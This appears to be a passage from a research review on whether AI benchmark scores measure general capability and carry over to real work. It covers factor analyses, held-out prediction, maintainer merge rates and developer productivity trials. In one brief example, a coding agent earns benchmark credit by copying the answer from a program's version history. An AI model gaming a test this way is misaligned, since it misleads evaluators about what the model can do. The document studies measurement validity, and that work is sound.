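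Zhang and colleagues blame the companies that withhold this access from outsiders, and Chen and colleagues' argument about incentives is another reason for benchmark designers to insist on it. Computing time is also an obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on high-end chips to tune their models and about 400 to test them. Many newer benchmarks also lack a practice set.

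It is unclear how far these results apply to the most advanced systems. The comparison of old and new models included none larger than 70 billion parameters or newer than mid-2024, and the other training experiments mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Leading developers may all prepare so thoroughly for the well-known tests that another round of tuning would change little. The remaining differences between their models would then mostly reflect capability. But if one developer has spent months training a model on long software tasks, a few thousand practice examples won't bring its rivals' models to the same level of preparation, and the evaluator would mistake the rest of its head start for capability.

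## Correlations between benchmarks and prediction of held-out scores

Outsiders can rarely train the most advanced models, but they can see how those models score on dozens of benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the scores probably have a common cause. Researchers look for this cause with statistical methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They also try to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the rest.

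### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. If the correlations are high, one number per model can replace much of the table. This number is usually the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model when the overall size of the weights is held fixed.

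If there are p benchmarks and every pair has the correlation r, the first component accounts for

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

of all the variation in the table. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a table of 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, and the actual share was 79.4%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of stating that the benchmarks correlate. It doesn't explain why they do.

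Factor analysis is a close relative that allows each benchmark some variation of its own. It represents model m's standardised score on benchmark b as

score = λ_b × g_m + e_mb,

where g_m is the model's position on the general factor, λ_b (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark reflects that factor, and e_mb is everything peculiar to the benchmark, including chance. The predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst chooses the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and adds further factors if one isn't enough.

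Parallel analysis, a common way to decide how many factors to keep, compares the components of the real table with those of random tables of the same dimensions. It keeps components that are larger than nearly all of their random counterparts. In Zhu's data, the first component had a size of 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79, and the second had a size of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule keeps one factor. Other rules and datasets give different answers. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60.

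### Epoch's correlations and its single scale

Epoch AI also found high correlations between the benchmarks in its own database, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's notes on its method reverse these two medians, and its page gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, which makes the individual correlations very uncertain.

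Epoch's Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the outset. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models pass that point. On the original scale of the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the equation predicts σ(−1.2), or 23%, for GPT-4 and σ(1.95), or 88%, for GPT-5.

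Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. It also sets WinoGrande's slope to 1. Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. This matters because Epoch had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

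The single scale fits well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Epoch used those same scores to place the models on the scale, so this does not show that the scale can predict scores it hasn't seen.

METR's time horizons provide a better test. Epoch used about 60% of the models METR had measured to estimate how time horizon depends on capability, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a measured time horizon. The result is good evidence that combining benchmarks is better than relying on one, but weaker evidence that the index captures general capability. Time horizons and index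 values both rise from year to year, so release date alone might have predicted the horizons nearly as well.

### What remains after the general dimension

The residuals, or differences between predicted and actual scores, show where a single measure of overall capability predicts poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher.

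Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns of this kind across the whole dataset. The first principal component captures about half of the variation in scores, with positive weights on all the benchmarks that contribute most to it. The second has positive weights on tests of office tasks and computer use, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that rank highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. However, this second component is only about as large as the largest component expected in random data, and Epoch had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from similar models.

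Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis, uses this pattern to weigh Epoch's two explanations for scores rising together. He calls them the "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and the "contingent" world, in which developers work on every ability separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product.

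The contingent world differs somewhat from the adaptation reading, because accounting skill learned only from accounting data is still a real skill, even if it doesn't carry over to anything else.

### Why one factor fits both readings

If developers prepared for all popular benchmarks together, the scores would show a strong general factor. Suppose a model's score on any popular benchmark is the sum of three independent parts, consisting of general capability, preparation for popular benchmarks as a group, and a part specific to that benchmark. A score on an obscure task is the same sum without the preparation part. The table compares two sets of models.

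| | Mostly capability | Mostly preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of general capability | 9 | 3 |
| Variance of shared preparation | 0 | 6 |
| Variance peculiar to each test | 3 | 3 |
| Correlation between two popular benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between a popular benchmark and an obscure task | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Any method that uses only the popular benchmarks finds the same factor, equally strong, in both fields. Adding other popular benchmarks would not reveal the difference between the fields, because scores on them would reflect the same preparation. Only a measurement of performance on the obscure task would reveal it.

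Progress over time can also produce a general factor, even without preparation. Suppose maths and office work are separate abilities, and scores on them are uncorrelated among models released in the same month. If both improve over the years, and release date accounts for three quarters of the variance in each, their correlation across all models is still 0.75. Epoch warns about this effect in its collection of METR results, which runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Differences in model size have a similar effect on correlations.

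An analyst can subtract the part of each benchmark score that model size or release date predicts, then measure the correlation that remains. This removes coincidental trends, but it also removes real gains in general capability if bigger or newer models are more capable. A factor that shrinks after this adjustment could therefore have reflected either coincidental trends or general capability.

### Adjusting for model size

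Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share (the communal variance). To adjust for model size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the number of parameters for each task, subtracted the curve's prediction from every model's score, and correlated the remainders. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

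Three quarters of the average correlation thus remained after the adjustment, and size explained a little under half of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns nevertheless concludes that the factor is an illusory stand-in for size. The main evidence is that the largest factor accounts for only 41% of the communal variance in Kearns's preferred model. But that model differs from the original both by including size and by converting the scores to something like log-odds. When Kearns converted the scores without including size, the largest factor also accounted for 41%, so the conversion caused the drop.

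Even a factor that followed size perfectly could be general capability, because training a larger model is one of the main ways to produce a more capable one. The remaining correlation of 0.48 doesn't show whether the factor is general capability either, because models of the same size still differ in how much data they were trained on, how recent they are, and how much training they had on multiple-choice questions, the format of all 19 tasks.

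*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. It compared several factor structures by how well each predicted held-out answers. A single general factor scored 0.90, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95 but reproduced the correlations between questions less well.

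A factor specific to one benchmark could be a specialised skill or preparation for that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also found that model size accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores and the model's contributor for about 9%, more than either its architecture or how it was tuned. Contributors may differ in how much they prepare for the leaderboard, but the contributor figure also includes differences in documentation and in training that nobody recorded. Hardy and colleagues warn against interpreting it as the effect of particular people.

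### Predicting economic benchmarks

Zhu's study covers more recent models and adjusts for release date rather than model size, because companies seldom publish the size of their leading models. The data come from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of 548 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort), 421 had enough scores to include, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The main results are based on those 96.

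Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. In GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional assignments. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking the model uses software tools to serve a simulated customer. Zhu wanted to know whether these four tests measure anything that the eight tests of knowledge, science, coding and instruction-following do not.

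When Zhu extracted three factors, the first carried 74.5% of the common variance. (With only one factor, its share would be 100% by definition.) Release date predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. Zhu had planned to count a drop of at least 15 points as substantial, and reports the 14.9-point drop as failing that test. The 0.1-point shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7.

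The first factor's share depends on which model configurations are included and how the scores are scaled. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, and to 91.8% when Zhu converted the scores to log-odds. A similar conversion lowered it in Kearns's data. Comparing these percentages between studies therefore gives little information about how general the models' abilities are.

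Parallel analysis kept only one factor even after the adjustment for date, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but so did a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, and a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers. This makes it doubtful that the factor is specifically economic.

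Zhu then turned from structure to prediction with a leave-one-benchmark-out test:

1. Choose a benchmark as the target and remove its column from the table.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. In the other four groups, summarise the remaining 11 benchmarks and fit a formula that links the summary to the target scores.
4. Use the formula to predict the target scores of the group set aside, and repeat until every group has had its turn.

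Recomputing the summary each time keeps information about the models being tested from leaking into it. The table shows how well different summaries predicted the economic benchmarks, with error measured in standard deviations of the target score.

| Information used | Error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 scores | 0.474 | 77% |
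| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 0.438 | 80% |

Zhu's planned comparison was between predictions from the average score and predictions from the three factors. The squared error was 0.225 with the average and 0.187 with the three factors, a reduction of about 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The three factors reduced the error on each economic benchmark, although the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero. With one configuration per model, the overall reduction was almost the same, at 0.038.

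Zhu concludes that a structural test and a predictive test can disagree about the same benchmarks. Parallel analysis did not support keeping more than one factor, yet several factors predicted scores better than a single number did. This can happen because information can improve predictions even when it is much too weak to stand out from random data as a factor. But the extra information was not mainly about the economic benchmarks. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the economic ones.

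The advantage also depends on the prediction method. The results above come from ridge regression, which adds up the inputs with weights that it keeps small. Zhu also tried two methods built from decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups. With these, three factors did worse than the average score, by 0.23 for one method and 0.18 for the other. The linear result deserves more weight because the tree methods were less accurate to begin with, and 96 cases are few for learning how three related inputs combine. Still, the gain of 0.037 reflects the prediction method as well as the benchmarks, and Zhu had not specified in the study's plan which method would count. Zhu's own file records show that the plan existed 59 minutes before the data, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards.

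Adding the plain average to a prediction based on release date and scale cut the squared error from 0.55 to 0.22. The correlations therefore can't come only from newer models doing better at everything. Among models of similar age, those that do well on the other benchmarks also tend to do well on the economic ones.

### Held-out benchmarks are still benchmarks

Leave-one-benchmark-out testing is considerably easier than predicting performance outside the benchmarks, because step 3 fits its formula to scores that other models have already received on the target benchmark. The procedure fills in a missing score in an existing table, and could not predict results on a task that nobody has yet run.

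The held-out benchmark may also closely resemble some of the benchmarks used to predict it. When Zhu removed one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three stayed in, and the two versions of Terminal-Bench could help predict each other. Training a model on thousands of command-line tasks would raise its scores on both versions. Zhu acknowledges that removing all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test.

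All 12 benchmarks also appear on the same public leaderboard, so developers know which they are, and one company runs them all with the same harness. In the example of the two fields, one popular benchmark predicts another equally well whether the common cause is capability or preparation. Good prediction within the leaderboard can therefore rule out that the scores are unrelated, but it can't show whether capability or preparation connects them.

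Splitting the models at random makes prediction even easier, because the formula can be fitted to other models from the same company as the one being predicted, and those models were probably prepared in similar ways. A forecast for a new developer's model would not have this advantage.

### Commonsense tests and unseen model families

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, made the test harder in both respects by predicting results on tasks outside the set of benchmarks under study, for model families that were not used to fit the formula. They used 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from six families: Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral.

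The predictors were four widely used tests of common sense: WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to), HellaSwag (plausible endings), Social IQA (people's motives and reactions) and Physical IQA (how objects behave). All four have known flaws, and researchers have published repaired versions. For example, GoldenSwag keeps about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 questions. WinoWhat, an earlier work by Gevers, Daelemans and two colleagues, paraphrases WinoGrande.

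Gevers and Daelemans chose eight tasks that should draw on common sense in a richer context. False Beliefs tests whether the model can keep track of what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP tests whether it can follow the physical consequences of a series of actions. The others cover emotions, sarcasm, indirect requests, the order and timing of events in a conversation, and two kinds of unstated meaning (implicature and presupposition). To separate common sense from general ability, they also tested the models on grammar, advanced science and mathematics.

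Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors of scores on other tasks. Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had. WinoWhat changed the ranking, but its clearest effect was to weaken prediction, with a rank correlation with False Beliefs of 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. Removing ambiguous or badly written questions may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but any claim that it improves prediction needs to be tested.

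The commonsense benchmarks' high correlations were mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and some were with sarcasm. Several correlations with implicature were negative. The benchmarks were a poor guide for choosing a model. A model's rank shifted by an average of about six places out of 23 between a commonsense benchmark and one of the eight tasks, and the top three models usually differed.

Neither the social benchmark nor the physical one was reliably the best predictor of tasks in its own subject. Across all pairs, benchmarks correlated less with tasks that were supposed to match their subject than with tasks that were not. A high score on Social IQA is therefore weak evidence of social reasoning in particular, even where it predicts scores on some tasks.

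The benchmarks' predictive power could partly reflect general ability. Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and the control tests, and found no statistically significant correlations after correcting for multiple comparisons. But they could easily have missed a real relationship, because they made so many adjustments with only 23 models.

For the prediction test, they fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the score of every model in the sixth, repeating this until each family had been held out once. They compared a formula that used only size and the control tests with one that also used commonsense scores. Prediction performance is measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the overall average, and negative for worse ones. Macro-F1 is an alternative to accuracy that gives each answer category equal weight.

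| Task | Accuracy, R² | Macro-F1, R² |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Implicature, indirect requests | not above 0 | above 0 |
| Timing in conversations | above 0 | not used |
| Emotions, sarcasm | below 0 | below 0 |

Adding commonsense scores raised the R² for accuracy on TRIP by 0.41, from almost zero. On False Beliefs it raised the R² by 0.77, but this exaggerates the scores' value, because the formula without them had an R² of about −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average every time. The R² with the scores included, 0.48, is the fairer figure. It is a real success for prediction across families, but only False Beliefs and TRIP showed one of that size on both measures.

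The tasks may explain some of the failures. The one on emotions had only 31 questions, so a model's accuracy on it could easily be off by 9 percentage points, and no benchmark can predict chance errors. Gevers and Daelemans also treat the results as descriptive because there were only six families. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones might behave differently. However, the eight tasks were themselves public multiple-choice datasets scored in the same way as the benchmarks, which should have made prediction easier than it would be for open-ended work.

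The contrast with Zhu's results is smaller than it looks because the two studies made different kinds of predictions. Zhu predicted scores on a well-known benchmark from the average of 11 varied ones, using data that included models related to the target. Gevers and Daelemans used a narrow group of benchmarks to predict scores on small, less familiar tasks for model families that were not in the data. Both sets of results fit the view that a broad average is a good guide to a model's scores on other popular tests, but neither gives much support for treating a single benchmark as a measure of the skill it is named after.

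### What would make the evidence stronger

The simplest improvement would be to publish forecasts before the results exist. An analyst who can choose the number of factors, the type of formula and the models after seeing the scores will often find a combination that predicts them well. Zhu's switch from linear formulas to trees reversed the result, which shows how much such a choice can matter. A public registry with an independent timestamp would remove doubt about when the analyst made the forecast.

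The forecasts should then cover models released after the formula was published, from developers whose models were not used to fit it. This would show whether the relationship holds when training methods change. Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, so ten new models from ten developers would be much more informative than ten versions of one model.

Someone other than the analyst should choose the criteria, and developers should not know them in advance. In the example of the two fields, only the obscure task distinguished capability from preparation. Burnham similarly proposes comparing the general dimension with results on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. He points out that outsiders don't know a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it, and that tests leading models fail attract more attention than tests they do well on. An independent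 group could reduce the second problem by committing to publish every task it tries.

Finally, every forecast needs a competitor that uses release date alone. Newer models are usually better, so an index that rises steadily will appear to predict anything else that rises steadily. The useful quantity is the share of the date forecast's error that the benchmark scores remove:

1 − (squared error with date and scores) / (squared error with date alone).

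Suppose benchmark scores reduce prediction error by 60% on well-known benchmarks and by 55% on the undisclosed tasks. The general factor would then extend well beyond the tests that developers can prepare for. If the reduction on the undisclosed tasks were only 10%, shared preparation would be a more likely explanation for the correlation between the well-known benchmarks, provided that the undisclosed tasks were long enough to measure reliably and that the models differed on them. Comparing models released in the same month would be an even stricter test, because release date could not help predict their scores.

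## Comparing scores with results in real work

A result that matters to someone other than the tester, such as a software fix that a project accepts or an app that people use, is a stronger criterion than a test score, even on undisclosed tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between inferring capability from a score and inferring real-world usefulness from capability. The first inference fails when a coding agent without the skill gets the point by copying the answer from a program's version history. The second fails when an agent has the skill but a pop-up window or a CAPTCHA stops it.

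Real results are harder to interpret than test scores because so much besides the AI model affects them (the "other influences" in the simple model of gains). People who get a better model may give it harder tasks, which lowers its success rate. A company may start writing code faster than its reviewers can check it. Results also arrive late, often after developers have replaced the models. And people may not use a model for everything it can do. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in every major group of occupations, the share of tasks on which AI could plausibly save time is larger than the share for which people use Anthropic's Claude to a significant extent.

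### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes the hidden tests. In a real project, a maintainer, someone responsible for the program, also has to agree to merge the fix into the main version. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and had them review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

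The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' automated test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than their merge rates (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not solve the problem.

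METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

For a forecast of gains, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. METR estimates that the adjusted merge rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test score did. Without the adjustment, the difference was 15.5 points a year. These two figures are enough to work out both trends. If the test score rises by G points a year and the unadjusted merge rate by M, then

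G − M = 15.5 and G − M/0.68 = 9.6,

which gives M ≈ 12.5 and G ≈ 28. The adjusted merge rate therefore rose by about 18 points a year, and the carry-over ratio was about 18/28, or 0.66.

That ratio is very uncertain. The standard error of the 9.6-point difference is 5.5, so if the test trend really was 28 points a year, the ratio could be anything from about 0.3 to slightly above 1. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, merge rates seemed to rise faster than test scores. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

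The maintainers were also reviewing solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so a model that had memorised the original fix would probably have passed both the tests and the maintainers' review. The study is good evidence of how well an automated test replaces a human reviewer, but it can't show how the models would do on faults outside the benchmark.

### Developers' speed with and without AI

METR has also measured whether AI saves experienced programmers time on their own projects. In a trial from February to June 2025, developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). The best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, so a forecast of a large speed-up based on that score would have been wrong about the direction of the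 effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. In its February 2026 progress report, METR interprets the new data as a sign that recent models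 speed developers up materially, but it considers the size of the effect unknown.

Coding scores rose between the two trials, and developers' results seem to have improved too, but the size of that improvement is too uncertain to show how much of the gain in scores carried over to real work. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the central estimates of the time with AI are 119 minutes in the first trial and 82 minutes for the returning developers in the second, a fall of almost a third. The intervals run from 102 to 139 minutes in the first trial and from 62 to 109 minutes for the returning developers, so the data are consistent with anything from no fall to a fall of more than half.

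### More code than software

When AI speeds up coding, the amount of finished software may rise much less. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished versions by 30%.

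The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that each stage of production needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. More code does not help much if the same people still have to check it, combine it and decide what to release. With their estimates, the output y of a stage is

y = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25 × h^(−3))^(−1/3),

where x is the output of the previous stage and h is the human work at this one, both set to 1 before AI. If x doubles and h stays the same, y rises by 43%. However large x becomes, y can't rise by more than 59%.

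Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from the measured effect of autocomplete on lines of code, gives the last column of the table. (A pull request is a proposed change that is ready for review.)

| Stage | Measured effect of autocomplete | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting value) |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
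| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

Demirer and colleagues chose the formula's two parameters to match these same effects, so the close fit is not strong evidence that human work is the bottleneck. The effects would shrink in much the same way if developers used AI mainly to write code of little value. New apps have become more common in most of the four marketplaces the team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, so these data don't show which explanation is right.

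Output can rise less than a benchmark score suggests even when the score is accurate. Suppose a benchmark perfectly measured how much autocomplete sped up writing code. Releases would still have risen by only 10%, and an analyst who judged the benchmark by releases would find a very low carry-over ratio even though no developer had prepared for the test. But analysts could blame a bottleneck for any disappointing result, so it helps to measure outcomes at more than one stage. If maintainers readily accept the new code but releases don't increase, a later bottleneck is plausible. If maintainers reject the code, the score becomes doubtful.

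Bottlenecks can also ease. Agents that work alone raised the number of pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. If later agents also took over much of the reviewing, releases could rise quickly in a year when coding scores hardly moved.

### When the outcome becomes a target

Goodhart's law can also apply to outcomes at work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

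Much of that rise may have had causes other than AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, the estimate fell to 1.46 times. They prefer this figure but consider the exact size uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

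The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests overall. Both findings make deliberate gaming unlikely, but they don't measure how useful the extra code was.

However, the count of merged pull requests is a less stable criterion, because a change that passed review in 2026 had usually faced less human scrutiny than one that passed in 2024. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also approved more changes without writing a comment. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

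He and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from better models. Anthropic released three important models during the study, and the team looked for a jump in output after each. They ran the same analysis for an invented release in August 2025, when no model had come out, and found an equally large jump. Output was rising so steeply that the analysis would have shown a jump at almost any date.

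Demirer and colleagues have slightly stronger evidence that better models lead developers to produce more code. Among developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 became available. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete in 2022 showed no such rise, and the model underlying that tool did not change. But the Claude Code users were also gaining experience throughout, so the timing of a single rise doesn't prove that the new model caused it.

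### Changing only the model

Most workplace studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. These comparisons can show whether one generation of models is useful, but calculating a carry-over ratio requires outcomes for at least two models with different scores. Ideally, the people and their tasks would stay the same while the model changed.

In June 2026, a US export control directive made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

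Hua also examined five other model upgrades in 2026. Merge rates changed by −0.9 points after developers switched (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%). Hua concludes that gains on current coding benchmarks did not really lead to more finished work.

The merge rate is poor evidence for that conclusion. Before Fable 5 came out, the 297 developers already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the rate could rise by at most 7.3 points. If Fable 5 had enabled them to merge a third of the remaining pull requests in that time, the rate would have risen by 2.4 points, well within Hua's interval. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, perhaps after making many corrections.

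Having access to Fable 5 also did not always mean using it. After the suspension ended, only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named the model. Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for pull requests that used it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The weekly count is more informative because it has no fixed ceiling. Based on this count, an immediate increase of much more than 10% is unlikely, even though the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old ones on SWE-bench Pro. But the count covers only the week before and the week after each upgrade, and it weights trivial and difficult changes equally. It also wouldn't show whether developers used the better model to attempt harder work or spend less time checking, as they might have.

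A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each person worked either without AI or with one of 13 models, and experts graded the results out of 7. Merali also had the models complete the writing and analysis tasks alone, so readers can compare each model's own performance with the results people achieved with it.

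A tenfold increase in training computation raised the grade of a model's own answers by about 0.5 points, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether their model was weak or strong. People with weak models improved on what the model could do alone, but those with the strongest models submitted worse work than the model would have produced alone, even though a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay.

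Almost none of the difference in quality between weak and strong models carried over to the work of the people using them. Preparation for a test can't explain this, because the models and the people did the same tasks and the experts graded both by the same standard. The stronger models were better at these tasks, but nearly all of the gain was lost when people edited or ignored the models' answers.

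Merali estimates that each year of progress in models cut the time per task by 8%. However, the analysis assigns people who worked without AI to its starting date, November 2022, so part of the estimated trend may reflect the effect of having AI at all. Participants also used a plain text chat without tools, which probably limited the newer models most.

People do not always cancel out a model's gains in quality. In an earlier experiment, published under the same main title (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, again with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in training computation made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. How much of a model's improvement reaches the final product evidently depends on the job. Both experiments compare outcomes with computation or release date, not benchmark scores, so calculating a carry-over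 ratio would also require the models' scores.

### A test that followed real use

Code review tools are a more encouraging example, because researchers can compare results on a fixed test with what developers do. In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had listed 136 problems. They also collected the tools' comments on hundreds of thousands of public pull requests and used a language model to judge whether developers acted on each one.

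For the 11 tools with both benchmark and real-work results, the two rankings by precision (the share of a tool's comments that were useful) had a correlation of 0.69 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94). The rankings by F1, which also counts the problems a tool misses, did not agree. One reason is that developers often put off fixing real problems, so a tool can find something the experts consider important and get no credit for it in practice.

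The same study has some direct evidence about gains. Several tools' results with real developers changed suddenly, and many of these changes came close to a release by the tool's maker. In five cases, the team could run the fixed test on versions from before and after the change. The fixed test and the real-world results moved in the same direction all five times, and in four cases the sizes of the two changes were within 3 points of each other. If the directions had been unrelated, all five would have matched about 3% of the time.

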